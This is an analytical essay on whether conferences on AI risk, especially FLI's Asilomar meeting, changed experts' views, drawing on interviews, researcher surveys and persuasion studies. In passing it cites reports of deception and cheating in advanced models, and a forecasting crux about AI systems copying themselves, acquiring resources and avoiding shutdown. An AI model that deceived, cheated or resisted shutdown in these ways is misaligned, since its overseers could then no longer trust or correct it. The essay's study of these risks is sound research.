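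That is good evidence that Bengio's view of his colleagues changed after he met people who worked on AI safety and found that some had serious technical ideas. It is much weaker evidence about his private estimate of the risk, which Conn did not ask for. Most of his other comments were about familiar worries. He thought speakers had paid too little attention to people misusing AI, and he said a wake-up call was needed about military uses. He signed the principles to send a message, although he disagreed with some of the wording. For instance, he doubted that anyone could "assure" that an AI system's goals match human values.

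#### Bengio in 2018

More than a year later, in *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked Bengio about Musk's and Stephen Hawking's warnings that superintelligent AI posed an existential threat. "I'm not concerned about these things", Bengio said. He thought it was fine for some people to study the question, but he considered such scenarios science fiction, incompatible with the way people built AI. He also suggested that they might distract from problems governments could tackle immediately, such as killer robots and biased data.

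This is close to what Bengio had told Knight in 2016, and if anything a little more dismissive. Asilomar had not made him worried about superintelligence, but he did become more active on other risks. He helped to start the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and later led an international working group on responsible AI. He could have taken some encouragement for this from Asilomar, where he told Conn that researchers had authority they should be using.

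#### What changed his mind

Bengio described his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* in August 2023. He wrote that he had already read the case for concern in 2019, in a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood intellectually that an AI might pursue something its makers did not intend, and he accepted that this could threaten humanity. But he did not worry, because he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He expected society to enjoy large benefits long before any danger arrived, and he believed nobody could design safety mechanisms for machines of an unknown kind.

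OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it used language and how often it at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, an ability he had spent years trying to add to deep learning. As far as he could tell, its designers had changed nothing fundamental and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He now estimated, with 90 per cent confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

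His reasons for not worrying had depended on the long wait, so they no longer held once he stopped expecting it. In Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, an imaginary sceptic says it is a waste of time to prevent risks from machines nobody understands yet, and asks whether anyone could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio replies, "I used to think exactly like this".

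In the same essay he gives a formula for the risk of catastrophe if society carries on as it is:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × [1 − P(D)]

A means that people will know how to build a superhuman AI within ten years, at a price a medium-sized company can afford. B means that, if A happens, someone deliberately gives such an AI a catastrophic goal. C means that someone makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, perhaps by accident. D means that existing defences then protect people. The expression in the first square brackets is the chance that B or C happens, assuming the two are independent.

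Bengio gives no numbers, but invented ones show how much his change of timing could matter. Suppose a researcher puts B and C at 50 per cent each and gives the defences a 60 per cent chance of working. The chance of B or C is then 75 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe once A has happened is 0.75 × 0.4, or 30 per cent. If she gives A a 1 per cent chance within ten years, the total risk is 0.3 per cent. If a new chatbot persuades her to raise A to 50 per cent, the total rises fiftyfold to 15 per cent, even though she has heard no new argument about why AI might be dangerous.

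Bengio also came to treat uncertainty about the future as a reason for caution, rather than only a reason not to speculate. In 2018 he borrowed LeCun's metaphor of researchers who climb a hill and see more hills from the top. He concluded that nobody could tell how many breakthroughs remained, and he refused to guess a date. In the 2023 essay, the imaginary sceptic uses nearly the same image, with mountains instead of hills. Bengio agrees that there may be another mountain, but he answers that there may not be, and that he would rather prepare, with billions of dollars going into the climb and so much at stake.

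His feelings also made the arguments harder to accept. He wrote that it was painful to think his life's work might be destructive, and that people protect themselves from such thoughts with reassuring arguments. He often thought about his grandchild, who was 20 months old. The wish to avoid painful thoughts may help explain why Russell's book had so little effect on him in 2019.

#### What Asilomar may have contributed

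Bengio does not mention Asilomar in his account of changing his mind. He credits Russell's book with making him more aware of the risk, and he cites a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge in May 2023 about the advantages digital machines have over brains. Computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. Bengio had signed FLI's letter calling for a pause before the talk, so the talk probably strengthened a view he had mostly formed.

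Hinton is also the most useful comparison, because he is on neither of FLI's guest lists yet became alarmed at about the same time as Bengio. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* (2023) quotes Bengio as saying that the two had reached the same or very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, went to Asilomar and did not become alarmed. Three people are far too few to test whether the meetings changed minds, but among these three, attendance at Asilomar did not predict who would become alarmed.

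The meeting could still have helped Bengio act faster once he was worried, because he already knew whom to call. By 2023 he had known FLI for six years and had heard Russell present technical work on the problem, and that October he convened the first IDAIS meeting with Russell. The effect is plausible but modest, and Bengio has not claimed it in either essay.

His memory may also be unreliable on such points. In 2023 he said he had looked the other way on misuse and catastrophic outcomes. Yet in 2016 he told Knight that misuse worried him more than a takeover by computers, and at Asilomar he complained that speakers had neglected it. By 2018 he was speaking publicly against killer robots. Perhaps he meant only misuse on a catastrophic scale. But someone who has just been through a painful change of mind may remember his earlier self as more careless than he was, and may also forget a conference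 that influenced him a little.

His work has changed. He told TIME in August 2023 that he intended to move towards technical research on AI safety. By 2026 he was chairing the International AI Safety Report, a 220-page survey with contributions from 100 experts. At the launch he told the news site Transformer (2026) that several concerns had been only theoretical until that year, and mentioned early signs of deception and cheating in some advanced models. Asked whether people could solve alignment in time, he said he didn't know and was putting all his energy into the problem. The Singju Post (2026), which published a transcript of another interview, describes him as having moved from deep anxiety to greater optimism about systems that are "safe by design".

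### LeCun, Ng and Etzioni

LeCun had as much chance as Bengio to be persuaded at Asilomar. He gave a morning talk about human-level AI and then sat on the same panel as Bengio. He also agreed to the principles, and *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* names him as an example of a supporter who is sceptical of existential risk. His agreement does not show a new willingness to sign, because he had already signed the 2015 open letter without attending the Puerto Rico meeting.

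LeCun has kept his main objection. After a discussion with both men, Daou (2026) reports in *Safety vs Innovation?* LeCun's argument that language models are still "dumber than a cat" and that making them larger will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence. LeCun does work on what he calls objective-driven AI, in which designers build safety into the system's architecture. So he accepts that AI needs to be controllable, but sees this as an engineering task that researchers will manage as they go. Daou's account is second-hand, but it fits what LeCun has said elsewhere.

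In 2018 Bengio and LeCun both thought several more obstacles stood in the way of human-level AI. They disagree now largely because they drew different conclusions from the language models of the 2020s. No speaker in 2017 could have settled that question, since the models did not exist. When researchers' doubts are about timing, a meeting can introduce them to arguments and people, but it cannot offer evidence from systems that nobody has built yet.

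Ng's best-known remark on the subject dates from 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At Asilomar he appeared only on the panel about automation and work. Krueger believed Ng's views had shifted by 2016, but any shift was small. By October 2023 Ng saw the fear of human extinction itself as a problem, and he told The Australian Financial Review that large technology companies were stoking it to get regulation that would hurt their competitors. Bengio and Hinton became alarmed that year, but Ng, who had seen the same language models, did not.

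Etzioni's statements are the closest in time to the meeting, both before and after. In September 2016 he published an article in MIT Technology Review titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. Four months later he attended Asilomar, where he heard, or at least could have heard, Musk, Bostrom and Russell make their case in person. In September 2017, eight months after the meeting, he rejected that case in The New York Times, writing that Musk's talk of an existential threat was alarmist and confused AI science with science fiction. He did take other dangers of AI seriously, and in the same article he proposed rules for it, including one that would require an AI system to disclose that it is not human.

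### Selman, Dietterich, Rossi and Sutton

Selman probably did change his private belief, but mostly before FLI's first meeting. In his slides for Puerto Rico, he already described how concern had grown among AI researchers since the sceptical panel of 2009. Two years later he told Conn he was quite certain that the catastrophic risk was "not zero", and that even a small probability deserved serious attention from part of the field, though not from everyone. He also thought "dumb AI" could do harm sooner, when people trust a self-driving car to understand what driving is.

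Dietterich was president of AAAI when he attended the Puerto Rico meeting. Nine months later, in October 2015, he and Horvitz published *Rise of Concerns about AI* in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. They still doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, much as the 2009 panel had, and wrote that the idea ran counter to what computer scientists understood about the limits of learning and reasoning algorithms. But they wanted researchers to keep investigating how people might lose control of AI, even if the risk was very small and distant.

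Dietterich won one of FLI's grants, and in January 2017 he presented the results in a workshop session on control and on systems that recognise their own uncertainty. He also helped run the 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning.

Rossi's case is similar. She helped to organise both meetings, and by the time of the open letter she was co-chairing an AAAI committee on AI's impact and ethics. At the 2017 workshop she gave a talk on value learning, the attempt to have machines work out what people want. She told the Future of Life Institute that value alignment was the principle "closest to my heart", but she wanted to widen it to cover systems that advise a human decision-maker. In her example, a person working in a team with a machine needs to trust that it shares their values, which is a reason to work on alignment whether or not AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

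Sutton took superintelligence more seriously than most of the others and drew a very different conclusion from it. He spoke in Puerto Rico and attended again in 2017. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that digital intelligence or augmented humans would inevitably succeed humanity as it is now, and encouraged people to think positively about it. He sees this outcome more as humanity's achievement than as its defeat, though an organiser might assume that a researcher who comes to believe in superintelligence will also come to fear it.

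### The interviews FLI published

FLI published much of what participants said straight after Asilomar, and it had a stake in how the conference looked. Conn, who worked for FLI, asked signatories of the principles why they had signed, a question that people who refused to sign could not have answered. She also asked Bengio a leading question, whether he had thought less about AI safety before the conference.

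Even so, fewer interviewees than one might expect described changing their minds. When the Future of Life Institute introduced the principles, it published interview extracts from nine signatories. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, said that robots would not revolt but would pursue whatever goal people gave them, so people had to specify the right one. Toby Walsh worried about "stupid AI" in weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon did not want his research to make wars deadlier. Guruduth Banavar of IBM talked about privacy, and Kay Firth-Butterfield, who ran an AI organisation in Texas, expected profound change even from AI that was not advanced.

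Only Yampolskiy argued for preparing for superhuman AI, and he had written about the subject for years. None of the nine said in these extracts that the conference had changed their mind about catastrophic risk. FLI would have had good reason to feature such a statement, so its absence is some evidence that the conference did not change their minds.

This evidence is limited, because people may change their minds slowly or choose not to announce it. The public record also covers famous people more fully. Reporters have asked Bengio and LeCun about superintelligence for a decade, and both have stated their views so often that a reversal would be awkward. A less prominent professor could have left Asilomar worried and chosen different students and research topics without anyone ever asking about it.

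## What surveys and controlled studies show about moving expert opinion

Surveys reach thousands of researchers whom reporters have never contacted. They might have included a little-known professor who left Asilomar worried but would not appear in FLI's interviews. A few studies have also questioned the same people before and after they heard arguments about AI risk, which neither FLI nor IDAIS seems to have done.

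### Polls taken at the meetings

FLI asked its guests in Puerto Rico when they expected human-level AI, and asked again at Asilomar. Tegmark reports in *Life 3.0* that the median guest gave an earlier date at Asilomar. This may not mean that anyone changed their mind, because around 110 of the 158 Asilomar guests were new. Many of the newcomers worked for AI companies and may have expected fast progress all along. FLI has not published a separate comparison for the people who attended both meetings.

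Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players between the two meetings, and a guest could have moved his predicted date earlier because of that. An earlier date also doesn't imply more worry. Sutton, who is cheerful about machines succeeding humanity, could move his by decades without becoming more concerned.

The survey behind the Asilomar Principles was more relevant, but guests judged the wording of a text, and they judged the final versions only once. FLI's 2019 survey helped the organisers choose topics for panels. None of these polls compares a person's views on arrival with the same person's views on leaving.

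### The wider field since 2016

The best evidence about ordinary AI researchers comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at the field's main conferences. Katja Grace led its surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023, using mostly the same questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar survey from 2019.

One question appears in all four surveys. Respondents are asked to assume that machines can do every task, or nearly every task, better than human workers. They then assign probabilities, adding up to 100 per cent, to five long-run outcomes for humanity. The outcomes range from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst.

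| Year | People who answered | Response rate | Median chance of "extremely bad" | Want society to give safety research more priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 22% | 5% | 48% |
| 2019 | 524 | 20% | 2% | – |
| 2022 | about 700 | – | 5% | slightly under 70% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The 2016 percentages come from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), and the 2022 head count comes from AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the 2023 results and compares them with earlier rounds. The 2019 row counts only the researchers whom Zhang and colleagues contacted for the first time, but the 2 per cent figure also includes some people from the 2016 survey.

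The median researcher gave the worst outcome the same probability in 2023 as in 2016. The mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent between 2022 and 2023, and the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. In 2023, Bengio became alarmed and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. Grace and colleagues had widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the rest.

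Support for safety research grew from about half of respondents to 70 per cent, and nearly all of the growth came before the 2022 survey. This fits the hope in Tegmark's slogan about moving "from worrying to working", and it is a reasonable starting point for arguing that FLI's meetings changed the field.

Whether the meetings deserve credit is still hard to establish. The first round of the survey took place in May and June 2016, more than a year after FLI's first meeting in Puerto Rico, so the series has no data from before that meeting. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier poll, in which the median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050. That poll covered a different group of people, so it cannot serve as the missing baseline.

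In 2023 Grace and colleagues sent their survey to more than 18,000 working email addresses. Bengio and Selman are among the respondents who agreed to be named, but hardly any respondents had attended one of these conferences, and most can't have met Tegmark. Even if all 158 people whom FLI named at Asilomar had responded, and all had switched from opposing more safety research to supporting it, they would explain less than 6 points of the 22-point rise in support.

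The meetings could have influenced researchers who did not attend, through the open letter, the grants or a supervisor who came home with new ideas. Better language models, newspaper stories and dozens of technical papers could also have influenced them. To separate these effects, someone would have to ask researchers what they had read and whom they had listened to, but people are poor judges of what changed their minds.

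#### Dates, wording and colleagues

Expected dates moved much more than expected harm. In 2016, respondents collectively gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 by October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. Language models are the obvious explanation. Respondents answer the main question about harm on the assumption that such machines will exist, so someone who now expects them sooner has no reason to change the answer. Bengio became alarmed largely because his timeline shortened, and his answer to this question would not have shown that alarm.

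The wording of a survey question affects the answers at least as much as the year it is asked. Grace and colleagues asked 1,321 people how likely AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked 661 others how likely people's inability to control advanced AI is to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. An organiser who used the first wording before a meeting and the second afterwards could report that concern had doubled, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

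The 2023 survey also gives weak evidence of pluralistic ignorance. Of 671 people asked, about 55 per cent thought that concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet most respondents themselves gave the worst outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Some researchers apparently take their own worry seriously but attribute other people's to confusion. However, the question didn't distinguish colleagues from the public, and nobody asked respondents to guess what share of AI researchers would give a figure as high as theirs, which is the belief a meeting of peers should change first.

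The low response rates could bias the results in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk, offered $50 for taking part, and found no sign of a large bias. They also thank Tegmark and Tallinn for help with the research, so the survey is not fully independent of people connected to FLI.

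According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace led a fourth round in 2024, but its results were still to come. More recent opinion seems to have moved towards caution. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35 per cent wanted slower progress and 38 per cent wanted faster progress. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but if the shift is real, it came long after FLI's first two meetings and during three years of startling advances in AI.

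### Asking the same people twice

Of these surveys, only the one by Zhang and colleagues went back to earlier respondents. In 2019 they wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, so the Asilomar meeting took place between the two rounds. Eighty-four people replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to usable answers from the first survey.

The 49 researchers surveyed twice first gave a collective 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2062. Three years later, they moved that date to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, since a sample of 49 can reveal only a large shift, and the comparison covers only their timelines, not their views on danger. But it shows that researchers can be re-interviewed and that their opinion can drift away from concern. In that case, a meeting that kept its guests' views steady would have had an effect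 that nobody noticed.

Views drift over shorter periods too. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). In summer 2025, and again nine months later, it asked them how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 of a level and the superforecasters' by 0.39. About a quarter of the participants moved by more than a full level, some up and some down. These changes happened without the institute holding a conference for the panel, so the organisers of a meeting could easily mistake similar drift for the meeting's effect.

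#### A talk at Harvard

The closest thing to a proper before-and-after test of an event took place at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had called Puerto Rico a turning point, summarised the case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterwards. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matches the anonymous answers of 89 people who completed a questionnaire both before and after the event.

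The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, a move of only one range among the seven that respondents could choose from. Of the respondents, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Familiarity with the arguments made a large difference, as shown in the table, which omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject.

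| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is less discouraging than it first looks for anyone who hopes to convert experts, because "expert" here means someone who rated themselves an expert on the arguments about AI risk. A distinguished computer scientist may know very little about those arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. A roboticist who had never read Bostrom would belong in the top row, while Etzioni, who had already written against the idea that superintelligence was a threat, would belong much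 lower down.

The study has serious weaknesses, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Only 8 of the 89 people were faculty or academic researchers. People answered the second questionnaire right after a persuasive talk, when some may have felt pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a month. Forty people answered beforehand but not afterwards, and people who were bored or unconvinced may be over-represented among them. Soares both gave the talk and measured its effect.

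### Weeks of structured argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave participants much longer to work through disagreements than a three-day conference does. It ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts. They then discussed the questions online, with superforecasters and experts in separate groups, and could revise their forecasts. Finally, each group saw other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise again. The organisers rewarded accuracy and sometimes also rewarded participants for predicting what their peers would say. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process.

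Large disagreements remained after all this. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of forecasts for extinction caused by AI before 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent. Neither side has since proved the better forecaster. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

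The institute then tried a more intense version, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all experts, mostly referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks they read, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

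| Group | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed, while the worried group's fell by five points. Three of the six people in the worried group who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so talking to sceptics was not the only influence on the group. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

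The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The two groups were much closer on the risk over the next thousand years when it included severe harms short of extinction. The worried group put that risk at 40 per cent and the sceptics at 30. Much of their disagreement was about how soon disaster could come and whether a theoretical argument with many steps deserves much weight.

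One crux was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030, and both groups thought they would learn a lot from the answer. So people who had not changed their minds after 80 hours of argument still expected to be influenced by colleagues they respected. A professor at Asilomar who saw another professor take alignment seriously got that kind of evidence, whatever she thought of the arguments.

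The result may not apply directly to FLI's conferences, mainly because the participants differed. Most of the sceptics in the collaboration were skilled amateur forecasters with no laboratory or reputation in AI to protect, and its organisers had picked everyone for the strength of their disagreement. FLI's guests included many people with moderate views. They met in person, ate together, and could win grants or find collaborators. A meeting may therefore change what people say and work on more easily than the collaboration changed what they believed. But it would be surprising if a few panels and walks on a beach changed a firm sceptic's private estimate more than eight weeks of argument did.

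*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers projects on other subjects in which scientists who disagree design an experiment together to settle the dispute. About 34 per cent of participants reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no updating, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Few abandoned their original theory, and they usually came away with a more nuanced version of what they already thought. The same is probably true of scientists who attend a conference on AI risk.

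### When a poll reports the guest list

Organisers of recent events have published little that could settle whether such meetings change expert opinion. FAR.AI holds Alignment Workshops for researchers. The 2025 workshop in San Diego was the largest yet, with over 300 registered attendees, many of them there for the first time (Gleave, 2025, *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*). That is good evidence of growing interest in alignment, but people who register for an alignment workshop have mostly decided already that the subject is worth their time.

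The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, brings AI researchers together with politicians' advisers, trade unionists and others. Second Thoughts' *Reflections on The Curve* (2025) collects comments that the organisers requested from a few of the 350 attendees after the 2025 event. Several had learned something about other people. Sam Hammond, an economist at a think tank, was struck by how easily such different groups could talk to each other. Jack Clark of Anthropic noticed that the hard right and Californian alignment researchers shared some worries. None of the contributors described changing their own estimate of catastrophic risk. The comments are hand-picked, but they suggest that mixed meetings change people's beliefs about others more readily than their other beliefs.

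The Curve also held an informal poll, in which attendees stuck pins in a board to show how important AI would be, on the same scale that the Forecasting Research Institute uses. Most chose level 10, comparable to the rise of the human species, while the institute's experts averaged about 8 for the year 2040. Only one pin was as low as 8, and the person who set up the board later said he had put it there himself to show people that they could. Attendees could see each other's pins, which may have influenced their choices.

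A survey of an invited group mainly reflects whom the organisers invited. Before a private summit on existential risk in February 2026, the organisers surveyed the people who were coming. A critic objected that they had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, had them read memos by leading figures who held those ideas, then polled them and announced that leaders in the field agreed. The organisers replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. If so, the results mostly reflect who was invited rather than the influence of the memos.

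The next table puts that group beside two others who answered similar questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment.

| Group | When asked | Answers | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 1,321 | 5% |
| Guests of the summit on existential risk, before it began | February 2026 | 59 | 25% |
| The Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | 89 | 40–60% |

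The wording differs a little, and views may have changed between 2023 and 2026, but these gaps are far larger than the six points by which the average Harvard listener moved. An organiser who wants worried attendees can get them much faster by choosing whom to invite than by persuading the guests.

The same speakers can also seem less persuasive to a different audience. In June 2016, between FLI's two meetings, the White House and Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on AI safety. The speakers included Horvitz, Richard Mallah of FLI, and Dietterich and Tom Mitchell, who had both been in Puerto Rico. One attendee's notes describe amused reactions when Horvitz called superintelligence the elephant in the room, and a general belief that losing control of AI was not a serious issue. This was one person's impression, but it dates from a period when FLI was describing the field as largely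 persuaded.

### A better test

Organisers could find out whether their meetings change minds without much money and without giving up confidentiality. They would send each invited scientist a short private questionnaire before the meeting, another within a few days of its end, and a third a year later. An outside researcher would hold the answers under code numbers, so that neither the organisers nor the other guests could see who had said what. It should cover the four kinds of change separately:

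1. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100?
2. Would you say so to a reporter, under your own name?
3. What share of the other people invited would give an estimate at least as high as yours?
4. How much of your research time, teaching and funding goes to reducing the risk?

The first question needs identical wording every time, and it should specify assumptions such as the pace of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. If the question left the pace open, a guest who had only become more impressed with the latest model would seem to have been persuaded that AI is dangerous. The researcher can work out the correct answer to the third question from the replies to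 the first, so the test could show whether guests' views of their colleagues had become more accurate or just more flattering. The researcher can check answers to the fourth against papers and grants.

The test also needs a comparison group of people who did not attend. The easiest to find are those who were invited and wanted to come but had a clash of dates, because the organisers already have their addresses. They also read the same news as the guests and have similar standing. People who declined because they thought the subject silly should go in a separate group, since their views might have developed differently from the guests' even without the meeting.

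In an invented example, 60 guests answer a survey before a meeting. Forty of them answer again a year later, as do 30 people who missed the meeting because of a clash of dates. Between the two surveys, a company releases a much more capable model.

| Who is counted | Average estimate before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guests who answered each time (60, then 40) | 9% | 18% | +9 points |
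| The 40 guests who answered both times | 12% | 18% | +6 points |
| The 30 absentees who answered both times | 10% | 15% | +5 points |

The organisers could truthfully announce that their guests' average estimate had doubled, but the meeting accounts for only one point of the nine-point rise. Three points came from losing the 20 guests who did not answer the last questionnaire, who had started at only 3 per cent. The other five points match the rise among people who did not attend, which was presumably due to the new model.

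The raw figures can also understate a meeting's effect. If the absentees' figure had fallen by four points over a quiet year while the 40 guests' figure stayed at 12 per cent, the meeting would have made a difference of four points, even though the guests' figure had not changed.

One meeting would rarely include enough people to measure its effect reliably. If individual changes typically vary by about 15 points around the average, a comparison of 40 guests with 30 absentees has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. The one-point effect in the example could therefore be anything from a fall of six points to a rise of eight. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so several organisers would have to use the same questionnaire and pool their results. Measuring changes in answers about colleagues may take fewer people, because a good meeting could change those answers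 by 20 or 30 points.

Absentees are also an imperfect comparison group. They may hear about the meeting from friends or read its statement, which would make its effect look smaller than it was. And a scientist who moves another appointment to attend was probably keener from the start than one who doesn't. Drawing lots for places would deal with the second problem. Organisers could still invite Bengio outright if they insist on having him, then draw lots for the last 30 places among 60 equally suitable people and promise the losers a place the following year.

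The third questionnaire is the most likely to fail, because busy people ignore emails from conferences they attended a year ago. IDAIS has an advantage over most conferences because many of its participants return. Its organisers could give them the follow-up in person and would need to email only those who did not come back.
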